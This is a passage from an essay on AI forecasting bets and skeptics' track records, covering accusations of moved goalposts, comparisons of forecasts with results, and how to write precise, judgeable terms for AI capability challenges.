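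### New targets and reworded ones

People often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus said in 2022 that his had not changed since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. That is hard to check because a goal such as understanding the physical and psychological world has no pass mark. He wrote that he could retire if language models ever stopped being weak at it, but he didn't say what result would convince him.

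A critic who accepts that a system has met the old challenge and then sets a harder one is making a new claim. Marcus did this in July 2025, when he congratulated Alexander, set the five-character prompt and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If that prediction comes true, Alexander will still have won the original challenge.

A dispute can arise when a critic adds a condition to a forecast that is already being tested. Brooks did this when he began counting remote help against Waymo, though his 2018 taxi forecasts hadn't ruled out such help.

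The Riemann hypothesis could produce a dispute of this kind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but made two objections. One was that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, which is a good reason not to count the proof toward the bet. The other was that the work depended on Lean and its huge library of mathematics, which have no equivalent in fields such as medicine or business. He compared it to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which didn't lead to much else. He was arguing about general intelligence and share prices, not scoring the bet. The discovery task doesn't require the method to work in other fields, so judges who required that would be adding a condition. The terms do let them consider how general a system is, but Claude is far more general than Deep Blue was.

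Some demanding standards are much older than the AI systems they exclude. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after mathematicians have read it, criticized it and used it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the same test to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. They call the release industrial pollution because nobody has enough attention to absorb so many proofs. They haven't moved the goalposts, since their test is the one from 1979, but it applies to what the mathematical community knows, not to what a machine can prove.

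Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, takes nearly the opposite view of the release. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in those papers could do many new things with them. He too wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, but they disagree about whether the results are valuable before people have understood them.

### The skeptics' record and everyone else's

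Marcus made his count in an essay about Musk, whose April 2024 forecast of smarter-than-human AI by around the end of 2025 had failed. On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says Musk simply moved the date. The new claim is close to the old one but leaves out physical work. If the new date proves right, something Musk expected in about 20 months will have taken about 44.

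Musk is an easy opponent, though, and most forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were too optimistic, but only a little. These are some of his comparisons, including two of his own forecasts:

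| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
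| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Mathematics was also one of Marcus's worst misses. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was about as wrong as the experts, but he stated his view more confidently. The last row covers more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences, and Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

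Other evidence favors the skeptics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but scores ended the year nearer 80%. One enthusiast listed in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was too early by less than a year. Todd also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most forecasters expected, and Marcus was right about this too.

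A skeptic's forecast about a business doesn't test what neural networks can do. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, scored a critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". The forecast was poor, as Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

A skeptic's score also depends on how many tasks a challenge requires. An early Metaculus forecast strongly favored Marcus in his bet with Brundage, who needs AI to complete eight tasks to win. Forecasters on the same site saw a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. That is essentially the bet he offered Musk in 2022, so these forecasters would have expected him to lose it.

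### Terms that would settle a challenge

Daniel Litt, the mathematician who questioned the bet's proof task, made a better-defined wager of his own in March 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* gives the terms. Litt would pay Tamay Besiroglu $750 if, by 2030, AI could produce number theory papers on its own that were as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay him $250. Litt would judge the quality himself, without waiting for a journal's decision.

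Those terms set the field, the standard, the judge and the amount of human help. A similar prediction from Planned Obsolescence was hard to score because it didn't specify whether AI had to explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. The writer eventually decided that AI had beaten it "in spirit".

Litt conceded in August 2026, although by his own account AI had not yet met the terms. His concession is good evidence of what he expects, but the challenge was still open. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but found that the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics, so a better test would have sampled several areas.

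The criteria for physical tasks can be just as precise. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the seven events in the bet required a robot to wash dishes, unload the machine and stack everything in a cabinet without breaking anything or taking more than 120% of the average human time.

The novel-reading task could be made equally clear. The two sides might agree now to buy 20 novels on the day they come out in 2027. Readers would write ten questions about each, half of them about things the book only implies. The system would get the text and one attempt, with no internet access or human help. Markers would grade its answers alongside those of people who had just read the book, without knowing which were which. The system would pass the test if it did at least as well as the median reader on at least 18 of the 20 novels.

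The number of trials should match the reliability at stake. A system that succeeds only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 20 independent trials:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

Twenty successes in 20 attempts are good evidence of a success rate above 86%, but equally good evidence of a rate above 99% would take about 300 successes in a row. Both sides should also write down beforehand what a pass would show, so that nobody can later exaggerate it as mastery or dismiss it as a trick.

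Challenges with precise terms tend to favor AI, because tasks that are easy to specify are often easier for AI to do. Planned Obsolescence made this point about its own forecasts for 2026. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but nowhere near able to organize a 100-guest wedding, with its venue, caterers, photographers and seating chart. A skeptic who wants a fair test of everyday competence should include some tasks like the wedding and pay human judges to score them.
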